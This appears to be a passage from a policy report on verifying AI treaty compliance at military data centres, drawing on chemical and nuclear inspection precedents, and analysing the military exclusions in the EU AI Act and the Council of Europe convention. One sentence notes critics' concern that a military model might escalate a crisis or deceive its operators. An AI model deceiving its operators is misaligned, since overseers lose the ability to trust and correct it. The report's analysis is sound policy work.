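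The drafters worry that governments might find unequal inspection methods unfair, especially if some have more say than others over who gets the lighter checks. If one country kept its military chips on a few closed bases while another rented them from commercial providers, a rule written for bases would give the first country lighter checks for the same work. The complaint would be weaker if every site had to meet the same standard of proof and only the method varied. A common standard would also remove a reason to move forbidden work to military sites.

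The approach therefore depends on methods that protect secrets and still produce strong evidence. The drafters doubt that remote monitoring can do this yet, because current technology probably has flaws that would let the chips' owner bypass it. Until it improves, they expect inspectors would have to stay on site continuously or the chips would have to stay off. Few defence ministries would welcome either option. But chemical and nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, and some of their solutions could carry over to AI.

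### Managed access at chemical sites

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reports that the inspectors can come at 12 hours' notice, although US law lets the president refuse them on national-security grounds. The convention protects secrets through managed access, which lets the host shield anything at a sensitive site that is unrelated to compliance.

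The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the procedure. The accusing state names the site, draws a boundary around it and explains its suspicion. Neither state's nationals may join the inspection team, but the accusing state may send an observer. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. If the host objects to the boundary, it can propose a wider one, and the two sides can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours. The host must let the team in within 108 hours of the team's arrival, and the inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

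Once the inspectors are inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. It can also ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room.

The host must still allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, subject to any constitutional limits on searches. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. It may not use national security to conceal a violation. The inspectors' report must also assess how much access and cooperation they received, so that any obstruction is on record.

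Parts of this would suit a military data centre, such as letting inspectors pick racks at random and watch the gates for departing chips. But the time limits suit chemistry better than computing. A host could have about five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in. An operator could delete the records of a training run well within that time, whereas chemical production can leave residues that a laboratory can find afterwards. The host may also log off its computers, which would hide what an AI inspector most needs to see. And inspectors are not allowed to search people leaving the site, any of whom could carry out a finished model on a drive.

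An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by requiring states to declare their military data centres in advance and keep continuous records. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives faster access to most declared facilities. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and the briefing before they enter may last no more than three hours.

Since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, nobody knows how effective managed access would be at a military site whose owner had something to hide. Other treaties offer more practical experience. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side kept inspectors at some of the other's facilities around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to hold a restricted item. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI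 Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25, so experts developed a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted.

Armed forces have accepted foreign inspectors when the inspectors' task was narrow, but they can withdraw that acceptance. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty in the START series, in August 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

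### A yes-or-no answer about secret plutonium

The Trilateral Initiative went further than managed access by trying to measure a secret object without revealing the measurement. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied how the agency could monitor plutonium removed from weapons programmes. The IAEA had to draw independent conclusions, but the two governments had to keep weapon designs from it, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to help others build nuclear weapons.

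In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, recalls that the parties considered verifying actual warheads but chose the easier option of accepting plutonium in classified shapes without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. They also looked for a sensor that could not pick up classified information. They found none, so they chose powerful instruments and restricted their output.

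Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, explain how the device would work. An operator puts a closed container into a shielded chamber. One detector measures gamma rays, which show what isotopes are present, and another counts neutrons, which together with the gamma-ray data give the mass of plutonium. A computer then answers three questions:

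- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons-grade material?
- Is the mass above an agreed minimum?

The inspector sees a green light for each yes and a red light for each no.

The rest of the device is the information barrier, which keeps the measurements secret and prevents outside interference. Metal shielding blocks stray signals, and one-way links carry only the permitted output. The computer has no hard drive and keeps secret data in memory that is erased when the power goes off. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

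The host might fear that such a device contained a hidden transmitter, while the inspector might fear that someone had rigged its lights. The designers therefore gave it two modes. In open mode, inspectors could test it on unclassified plutonium and see all the raw data, while in secure mode they saw only the lights. The measuring equipment received no signal about which mode was on, so inspectors could expect it to behave the same way in both.

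This was only partly reassuring in practice. The first two prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when engineers could not see the diagnostic data. Inspectors also had to test the device on unclassified samples that might be very different from the objects it was meant to measure. Langner and colleagues considered trust in the equipment one of the method's greatest challenges.

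It also mattered who supplied the device. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, explains that if the agency provided it, the United States and Russia would examine it by methods they would not disclose. They might then reject it without giving a reason, or even keep it. If they accepted it, the agency would have to make sure they had not altered it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they finished.

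### Why nobody used it

The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the agency from doing the job. Shea mostly blames politics. A separate US-Russian agreement on plutonium in 2000 took attention away from the project. The new Bush administration then rejected the disarmament agenda that had endorsed the project, and Putin's government was less supportive than its predecessor. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea 2001) noted at the time that neither government had made a legal commitment. In 2002 they declared the study a success and closed it.

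Mayhew also considers the loss of political will the biggest obstacle, but describes the technical and legal work as less complete. Besides the equipment problem, the parties had not settled when plutonium would count as permanently removed from weapons use, or who would pay. The cost was probably a minor issue, since one unofficial estimate put it at $10 million a year. The method covered only plutonium, not the highly enriched uranium used in many weapons. American and Russian scientists kept working on the device and demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the agency would still have to confirm that it could trust the equipment.

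Mayhew concludes that technical work should continue even when no agreement is in sight, because governments may lose interest before the experts finish. This is a good reason to build tools for AI inspection before negotiations begin, but it also suggests that good tools will not be enough to produce an agreement.

The nuclear task was easier than the AI one in an important respect. The device confirmed that something was present, and each state chose which plutonium to submit. An AI inspector has to confirm that something did not happen on any of the relevant chips. Even if one computing job passes inspection, the next might not, so the checks have to run continuously.

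One part of the Initiative is closer to the AI problem. Shea describes a plan for monitoring the plants that would turn the secret plutonium into reactor fuel. Inspectors would monitor everything that entered and measure the nuclear material that left, but would go inside only once a year. The parties also needed a threshold for how much missing material would be serious, and informally used 1% of the monitored stock to decide how many samples to check. An AI agreement would need a similar threshold for unexplained chip-hours.

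### The equivalent for AI

Harack and colleagues propose an AI version of the information barrier that relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code computed from a file. The code does not reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can check that the two match. An army could therefore give a rival the code for its training data today and prove months later that the data it submitted for testing were the same.

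A commitment is useful only if it comes from hardware that both sides trust. Inspectors from both countries would check the building, racks and wiring, then leave seals and sensors to detect changes. The chips are harder to check because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore favour simpler devices placed around the chips, for example in the network equipment. Both countries could examine these devices or build them together, perhaps after only several months of focused work, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread.

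Nvidia's H100 chips already support a version of confidential computing, which lets outsiders confirm agreed facts about a computation without seeing its contents. But Nvidia did not design that version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. This matters more in a military data centre than in most places, because the state that might cheat physically controls the chips. The sensors and seals would have to make up for the chips' weakness.

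The final part is a neutral data centre that both sides have verified, probably in a third country. The army would bring its records there and the rival its tests, and nothing could enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines in an emergency. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to the security problems. Several of their proposals depend on such a centre, so they think proving whether it can work is crucial for AI verification.

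Keeping AI data centres away from bases would protect other military secrets, but it would not help an army that wants to hide its chips from missiles. Harack and colleagues therefore also consider data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container at a joint facility. The army could then move it to a secret location, and the container would keep sending data to show that it was still sealed and complying.

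They call this idea highly speculative. A rival might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out where the container is from the time its sensors registered the event. The army would also have to bring the container back for inspection whenever it wanted to replace a broken chip. One compromise would be to use containers only for running finished models, and to do the training in large data centres at known addresses.

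### Following one classified training run

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to train a translation model on intercepted phone calls, and an agreement caps the size of training runs. Under the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the check could work as follows:

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the agency's data centre, confirm what chips it holds and how they are connected, and install monitoring devices.
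2. The agency loads its code, its recordings and the model it is starting from. The monitored hardware computes a commitment to each and sends the rival only the resulting codes.
3. During training, the hardware produces more commitments, which cover the data passing between groups of chips. The agency keeps the full record.
4. The finished model comes out locked with two keys, one held by each country. The agency cannot use it yet, and the rival cannot read it.
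5. The agency sends the encrypted record to the neutral data centre. A computer there confirms that the record matches the commitments and runs the rival's tests. These might add up the FLOP, repeat samples of the training or search for forbidden data.
6. Both governments learn whether the run complied. The centre deletes the record and, if the run passed, the rival releases its key.

The rival learns that the agency was running something, and when, but never hears the calls or learns what language they are in. The agency can review the test programs before they run to check that they don't leak secrets. The rival can also hide some of its test material so that the agency can't prepare for every test.

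The two countries would probably disagree about when the agency should send its record. The agency might want to wait, because old secrets are less sensitive, while the rival would want to catch a violation early. The double lock helps because the agency gains nothing from a forbidden model it cannot open. But it also lets the rival delay a lawful model by refusing to release its key. An army in a crisis almost certainly would not accept that delay, though a company might. Without the lock, the check could still detect a forbidden run, but perhaps only after the model was in use.

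If the automated tests were inconclusive, human examiners could look at selected parts of the record and report a single yes or no. There is some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But examiners would remember what they saw, so Harack and colleagues consider restricting where they may work afterwards and, at the extreme, having them live in isolation for years, though they think isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

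### What the check could miss or reveal

The scheme covers only the chips inside the monitored data centre, so it needs a separate way to find hidden ones. It also cannot fully check work that uses outside tools such as the internet, because information could enter or leave through them. A military system cut off from all outside networks avoids that problem, but the monitoring equipment still has to report to somebody. Harack and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could reliably verify a data centre that sends no signals out. Couriers could carry encrypted files, but the rival would then receive its evidence later.

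Extra sensors could make cheating harder, but they could also leak secrets. Someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it even when confidential computing is on. Measuring total power use over longer periods is much safer and still allows a rough estimate of how much computing took place. As with the plutonium device, the designers would have to collect sensitive measurements but release very little of them.

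The check is also better at measuring a training run than at judging what a finished model does. According to the superintelligence treaty proposal, it should be much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. The proposal warns that the second task will become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improve. An army that mainly runs models bought from companies might therefore pass every training check while using those models in ways the agreement was meant to prevent.

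Such an army could at least show that its chips were not training a large model. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting a group of, say, 128 chips by fast cables but giving the group only a very slow link to the outside. The link could carry text answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when many groups train a model together. Inspectors would need to check and monitor the hardware but would not need to see the software.

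This seems the most promising special rule for military sites in the near term, because it requires sharing little secret information and probably needs only minor changes to existing technology. It would fail if developers learned to train large models over slow connections, and it would not control how the army used the models it already had.

### How soon special rules could work

These methods are the main basis for Harack and colleagues' forecast that rules for data-centre computing would become verifiable after five years of serious effort. The researchers tried not to understate the difficulty, assuming, for example, that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency and that better algorithms might quickly reduce the number of chips needed. The five years would begin only when governments commit money and staff.

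*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing, each of which could in principle be sufficient. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, but states could probably get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. These could start sooner, but their effectiveness is less certain, particularly in an army, where secrecy laws and loyalty discourage people from talking to foreigners.

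Scher and Thiergart are hopeful about the wait for missing technology because physical access can often replace it. For example, inspectors who can walk through a data centre have less need of a secure chip that reports its location. This works much less well for military sites than for commercial ones, because armies object to physical access. In the first years of an agreement, special rules for the military would therefore have to be either more intrusive than armies would like or less reliable than their rivals want.

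Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about inspecting AI-enabled weapons because the methods above rely on a fixed building or a sealed box. A drone moves, and its owner does not want to reveal its location or how it makes decisions. Special rules could therefore cover the data centre where an army trains a model long before they cover the weapon that uses it.

Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at a US national laboratory, are more doubtful about verifying military AI in general. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards, but Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for detecting dangerous behaviour in an AI model before it happens. They also argue that verification would need a computing system that every participating country trusts, and no such system exists.

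Wasil and colleagues' closest comparison is the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification after decades of negotiation. Without it, the Soviet Union was able to run a secret programme in violation of the convention, which they note came to light through defectors. They blame the lack of verification on the number of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills, and the fact that most biological research has both civilian and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

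Much of this criticism concerns how models behave, such as whether one might escalate a crisis or deceive its operators. A check that adds up FLOP is not designed to assess that. But the point about a trusted computing system applies directly to the neutral data centre, and Harack and colleagues admit that securing it is an unsolved problem. The two papers largely agree on what is missing and differ mainly on how likely it is that anyone can build it.

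Fujimoto and Benz propose monitoring compute specifically in military AI rather than exempting armies. They think this would restrict civilian innovation less than monitoring everyone. They also hypothesize that the amount of compute may predict danger better in military systems than in AI generally, but leave this for others to test. However, inspectors who visited only military sites would miss most of the training, because the Pentagon mostly buys models that companies have already trained.

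## How far the EU AI Act's military exclusion reaches

The EU AI Act is a useful test of whether a military exemption stays narrow, because its drafters tried to define what counts as military use.

The Act is imperfect evidence about a treaty, because it is a law binding EU members rather than an agreement between rivals, and it gives no member the right to inspect another's data centres. It can show how governments bargain over an exemption and whether the line they draw is clear enough to apply, but not whether a state would hide forbidden work behind the exemption or how its rivals would respond. If anything, the EU should find it easier than most to keep an exemption narrow, because its members share a court that can overrule them, while the United States and China have no such court in common.

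### What the words exclude

Article 2(3) of the Act has three parts, reproduced in full in *Article 2 Scope*, an annotated text from the company Holistic AI. Under the first, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a government entrusts with the work. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The third excludes foreign systems whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

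The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the EU AI Act's military exclusion, and it affects sellers more than armed forces. Under Recital 24, a company that sells an image-recognition system to both armies and hospitals must make the product comply with the Act. But an army that buys it can still use it for military purposes without following the Act.

Whether the exclusion applies can also change after a system is sold. If a military system is used for civilian, humanitarian or police purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever is using the system must make sure it complies. The Act does not apply to an army's military use of a civilian product.

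"Regardless of the type of entity" means that the exclusion depends on what the system is used for, not who uses it. For example, under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a private operator that runs live facial recognition for an intelligence agency shares the agency's exclusion. However, the guidelines say the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, remain covered by the Act.

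The third part of Article 2(3) covers output because the Act normally applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use what their AI produces. If an American company analyses satellite images on servers in Virginia and sends a European army a list of tank positions, this clause means the Act does not apply. The clause would not exempt the company if it sent similar results to customs officers looking for smugglers.

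Article 2(3) is not a self-judging clause, because nothing in it makes the state invoking it the only judge of whether it applies. The Commission's non-binding guidelines leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. They also cite the Court's view that states may define their essential security interests but cannot escape EU law merely by invoking them. In practice, though, the agency using a system first decides whether the exclusion applies. The Act does not require the agency to register an excluded system, so outsiders may never learn that there is a decision to challenge.

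### A facial-recognition tool with two customers

Suppose a company builds a tool that recognises faces on live street cameras. Its duties, and those of its customers, would change as follows:

| Situation | The company | The user |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence service is the only customer and uses the tool to follow foreign spies | No duties | No duties |
| The service lends the tool to police who are looking for a robber | No new duty under Recital 24 | The police must make sure the tool complies |
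| The company starts selling the tool to police as well | Must make the tool comply | The police must follow the Act, but the intelligence service need not |

An intelligence service could use live facial recognition in public places without the limits that the Act places on police. The Act bans police from using it except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent specific threats to life or terrorist attacks, or to locate suspects in listed crimes. Even then, as Statewatch's *Automating Authority* explains, a national law must allow the practice, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

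The loan to the police is the weakest point because it makes a police force responsible for software that it did not build and that nobody designed to meet the Act's requirements. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think a military system used by police would probably fall into the Act's high-risk category, which carries its strictest requirements for permitted systems. They ask what would guarantee that those requirements were met. A regulator could not enforce them without first finding out about the loan.

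The police might also avoid the question by describing their operation as national security. Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, reads the Act as excluding police work of that kind, because the exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, not on which agency does it. Whether the police could do this for an ordinary robbery depends on how courts define national security.

### Whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models

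The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, the product someone builds around a model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the distinction is deliberate and that general-purpose models have their own chapter of rules. These rules matter most for comparison with a cap on training because they include the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. Two research exclusions in the same article mention "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters could have included models here too. On a literal reading, a company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU keeps its duties as the model's provider, even if every customer is an army. A government could reply that the first part of Article 2(3) protects its powers over national security in general and is not limited to systems. No court appears to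 have settled the point.

A defence ministry could probably train a very large model for its own use without any duties under the Act, even if the military exclusion in Article 2(3) did not exist. The duties for general-purpose models apply to those who place a model on the market. The Act also covers "putting into service", which includes a developer's own use, but only for systems. Research, testing and development before a model reaches the market are excluded too. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out arguments on both sides and concludes that it is still an open question whether the Act applies to AI used only inside the organisation that built it.

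This gap differs from the one a military exemption would create in a treaty. The Act regulates a market, so it barely applies to a model that nobody sells. Once a company sells a model, though, its duty to reduce systemic risks extends back to the model's development, as Pistillo points out. A treaty that capped training runs would apply from the start of training, whether or not anyone sold the result. Only the exemption would then keep a ministry's run outside the treaty, and the drafters would need to state plainly whether it covered models, systems or whole data centres.

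### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, excluded AI only if its purpose was exclusively military. Later that year, national governments in the Council of the EU extended the exclusion to national security, in a compromise text that Slovenia drafted while chairing the Council.

Even the military part of the exclusion was hard to apply. ECNL (2022) asked whether soldiers using facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission would be using it for a military purpose, and whether civilian staff on an EU security mission would be. The recital in the final text partly answers the first question by listing humanitarian work among the purposes that bring a system back under the Act. It leaves unclear whether the Act applies when a patrol is both protecting an aid convoy and looking for enemy fighters.

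*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, by the journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), gives the best account of the later negotiations, based on their analysis of more than 100 internal documents. On 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The governments had already added national security to the draft exclusion, and France was defending that addition. According to the journalists, France wanted the exemption to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting.

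The European Parliament resisted the national-security exclusion but lost in final talks with the Council and the Commission, which began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. A source in the Parliament called the dispute one of the toughest battles of the negotiation. The Parliament did win a requirement for independent approval of some police systems.

The final exclusion kept the word "exclusively" but covered defence and national security as well as military purposes, and applied to private as well as public bodies. A French-language legal commentary, *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024), likewise finds that the final text followed the governments' wish for a stronger exclusion. It considers the exclusion justified for autonomous weapons because these need worldwide rather than regional rules. This is a reasonable defence of excluding military uses, but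 it does not explain why the exclusion should also cover a domestic intelligence service.

Police forces lobbied too. Statewatch obtained a document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for changes to the governments' position. Those changes concerned separate exceptions for law enforcement, but again agencies had helped write the limits on their own work.

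The exclusion therefore widened during drafting, before anyone could abuse it. The risk of widening would probably be greater in treaty negotiations. The EU's elected parliament opposed the governments and had to approve the final text. Governments would negotiate a treaty among themselves, and all of them would have armies and intelligence agencies that stood to benefit from a wider exclusion.

### The conflict with La Quadrature du Net

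The governments had a recent court defeat in mind. In October 2020, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on national laws that required telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications and locations. The challengers included La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group. Several governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the laws protected national security, which the EU's founding treaty leaves to its members. The Court held that EU law does apply when a state requires a company to process data, whatever the state's reason. Only what the state does itself, without imposing duties on companies, falls outside EU law.

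Article 2(3) also exempts private companies whose purpose is national security. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to 2021, when governments tried to put an almost identical clause into a planned law on electronic privacy. Vogiatzoglou thinks the clause arguably contradicts the case law of the EU Court of Justice, which would override the Act.

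Constantino and van der Linden conclude more modestly from the ruling that the founding treaty did not require the EU to exempt national security from the Act. Their conclusion weakens the competence argument in Recital 24, because it suggests that the exclusion was partly a political choice.

The modest conclusion seems safer. In the 2020 judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted one directive and contrasted it with an older data-protection law. The older law excluded state-security work without distinguishing between public and private bodies, so the Court accepted that it might also exclude some company activity. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" makes the AI Act look more like the older law. Legislators can also choose not to regulate something they have the power to regulate.

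The Court could therefore uphold the exclusion and still require a government to show that its purpose really was national security. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, finds support for this in case law that lets judges examine whether a national-security claim is legitimate. But Rojszczak also argues that France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, distorted the ruling when applying it, and the Court is a weaker check if national courts can soften its judgments.

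### National security or public security

The exclusion's reach depends largely on the difference between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it covers. The Court defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society from activities that could seriously destabilise them, such as terrorism. EU law describes public security similarly, as protection from a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

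The Court distinguishes national security from public security by the nature and seriousness of the threat. A national-security threat is grave and either present or foreseeable, while public security also covers the permanent, general risk of crime and disorder. As Vogiatzoglou observes, nobody can apply that test when a product goes on sale, because the threats the product will address have not yet appeared. It is also unclear when a foreseeable threat becomes a general one.

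Some uses still clearly fall outside national security. The Commission's guidelines, citing the Court, say that national security does not include road safety or the administration of justice. Tracking a robber would not qualify either, unless the robbery were part of something much larger. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could cite national security to use AI to watch a climate protest. An ordinary march would be unlikely to meet the Court's definition, but Statewatch, which quotes the warning, adds that it may be more complicated in practice.

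Terrorism is harder to classify because it can be a matter for law enforcement, which the Act covers, or for national security, which it excludes. The Act lets police use live facial recognition to prevent a genuine and foreseeable terrorist attack, subject to approval and other safeguards. But the Court also gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. Officers watching a station for a suspected bomber might therefore need approval if the operation counts as policing but not if it counts as national security, even with the same cameras and the same suspect.

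A treaty that exempted "national security" would have the same problem, but without the Court's definition. Exempting only the armed forces would avoid part of the problem, though people could still dispute what "military" means, as ECNL's peacekeeping example shows.

### Other laws and commercial incentives

The exclusion may matter less than its wording suggests, because other laws still apply. EU data-protection law also excludes national security, but the EU Court of Justice limits that exception to purely governmental work. Vogiatzoglou argues that data-protection law still applies when an intelligence service trains a system on records that an internet provider collected. Only systems that use no personal data, or only the data of people outside the EU, would fall entirely outside that law.

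National law can also fill gaps. The Dutch intelligence service works under a 2017 statute that requires accurate, complete data and trustworthy algorithms. Constantino and van der Linden think these duties may resemble some of the Act's. They are less confident about countries whose intelligence services have a questionable record. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little impact because national constitutions still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, replied that oversight usually begins only after harm has occurred.

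For commercial reasons, the exclusion may also make little difference to the products intelligence agencies use. Agencies often lack the money and staff to build AI alone, so they buy it from companies that also want police and civilian customers. Vogiatzoglou expects such a company to need two versions of its product, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. But the Act's technical requirements are fairly basic, so the second version might not be worth building, and the company could sell the compliant one to everyone.

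Vogiatzoglou wrote this in December 2024, and the defence market has since become more attractive. The European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025) describes plans to let member states raise up to €800 billion for additional defence spending over four years. According to Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Europe's defence sector is already developing and deploying AI under the exemption. Companies that can earn more from armies alone have less reason to make their products comply with the civilian rules.

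The commercial argument would be even weaker under a cap on training, because a company can meet basic standards for accuracy and security and still sell its product, but it cannot make a compliant version of a model larger than the cap allows.

### How civilian rules reach defence suppliers

Some people in the defence sector worry that the exclusion protects them too little. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) calls the boundaries of such exemptions "porous" at best, because military and civilian users depend on the same technology. The paper covers several countries as well as the EU.

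Cheverton describes three ways civilian rules could affect armed forces. They could change which products are on the market, for example if rules for general-purpose models altered the models that military tools rely on. Courts could interpret civilian law in ways that restrict defence bodies outside combat. Civilian rules could also raise costs. If police could no longer buy a surveillance tool, for instance, its developer would have to spread its costs over fewer customers, and intelligence agencies might pay more. An enemy might also use public registers of AI models to study the models underneath a military system.

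These are forecasts, and PrimerAI, an AI company, sponsored the paper. But they are consistent with the Act, which regulates the seller of a mixed-use product even when it does not regulate the military user. They also support the hope of Trager and colleagues that rules for civilian AI would indirectly influence armies, though that influence depends on armies buying the same products as civilians.

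### What has changed since the Act passed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of the military exclusion. The central sentence of Article 2(3) is identical to the 2024 version reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says the amendments took effect on 27 July. They added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The original proposal dealt mainly with timing and procedure, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

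Official guidance has not widened the exclusion either. eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission's 2025 guidelines emphasise a narrow reading of the Act's exclusions. The Commission's defence plan of June 2025 restated that the Act does not cover exclusively military AI or research on AI before it is sold. The plan also included a reminder that governments can set up regulatory sandboxes, where developers test products under a regulator's supervision, for high-risk AI with military relevance. This suggests that the Act still covers some systems of interest to armies.

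The same plan shows that security exemptions in EU law can widen after adoption. The EU's main law on chemicals lets governments grant exemptions for defence, and the Commission complained that some were doing so too restrictively. It proposed to broaden the conditions for these exemptions and to add similar ones to two other laws on chemicals. It also told governments they could count defence readiness as an "overriding public interest" under several environmental laws. The AI Act's exclusion was already broad, which may be why the Commission did not propose widening it.

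Nobody has yet tested the exclusion's limits through enforcement. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that, a year after the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, no regulator had announced any action to enforce them. Statewatch expects the national-security clause to reach the Court of Justice eventually, but the court does not seem to have ruled on it yet. The exclusion's stable wording is therefore only weak evidence that intelligence agencies and police forces are applying it narrowly.

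## What the Council of Europe convention leaves out and who has joined

The Council of Europe's AI convention allows a partial test of the argument that exemptions persuade states to join. It is binding and open to governments outside Europe, and it exempts both defence and national security. The Council of Europe adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. Governments that join promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement.

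### The four limits in Article 3

Article 3 of the convention excludes defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention" (Council of Europe, 2024). Other members therefore have no basis in the convention for objecting to a member's military AI.

Under the convention's national-security clause, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities related to protecting its national security interests, "with the understanding that" the activities respect international law, including human-rights law, and the country's democratic institutions. A government can therefore apply the convention to its intelligence service but does not have to. Some commentary makes the clause look wider than it is. Babická and Giacomin, for example, quote it as covering "national interests", which could include trade or energy policy.

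The treaty's Explanatory Report, also from the Council of Europe (2024), interprets the national-security clause fairly narrowly, although its interpretation is not authoritative. The convention still covers dual-use systems insofar as their intended purposes are unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. National-security work must still meet the tests in existing human-rights treaties, but this adds little for states already bound by those treaties.

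The report adds little on defence beyond the link to the organisation's Statute and a reminder that other international law still applies. The convention's article on definitions defines only "artificial intelligence system", which leaves the boundary between defence and national security unclear. A government that wanted to avoid the conditions in the national-security clause would have a reason to classify an activity as defence.

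Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the Explanatory Report, a system should in principle comply with the convention once it is released, including in its design. This exclusion may be adequate for a human-rights treaty, but not for a cap on training, which must apply before release.

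The last limit is that the convention applies in full only to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf, for example under a government contract. For other companies, governments must "address risks and impacts" but can choose whether to apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two options.

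### One developer with a defence contract

Suppose a company uses one AI model for four products. It sells a chatbot to the public, checks benefit claims for a welfare ministry, translates intercepted messages for an intelligence service and analyses drone footage for the army. It is also training a new model. The convention places duties on the company's government, which would have to pass them on to the company:

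- The benefits work is fully covered, because the company is acting for a public authority.
- The chatbot's treatment depends on how the government has chosen to deal with private companies.
- The government may leave out the translation work, but it must still respect human-rights law.
- The drone work is outside the convention.
- The new model is outside until the company makes it available, unless the company tests it in a way that could affect people's rights, for example on real benefit claims.

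A government contract normally brings a company's work more fully under the convention, but a defence contract exempts it. If a company makes a chatbot and also supplies a product to the army, the army contract should not exempt the chatbot, because the defence clause covers only matters relating to defence. A model shared by both products is harder to classify. The Explanatory Report gives an assurance about dual-use systems in its discussion of national security, but no equivalent for defence.

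Babická and Giacomin raise the opposite problem, in which a developer builds a system only for the army and someone later finds a civilian use for it. The convention would presumably cover the civilian use, but the developer would not have had to consider the convention's requirements when designing the system.

### How the wording changed

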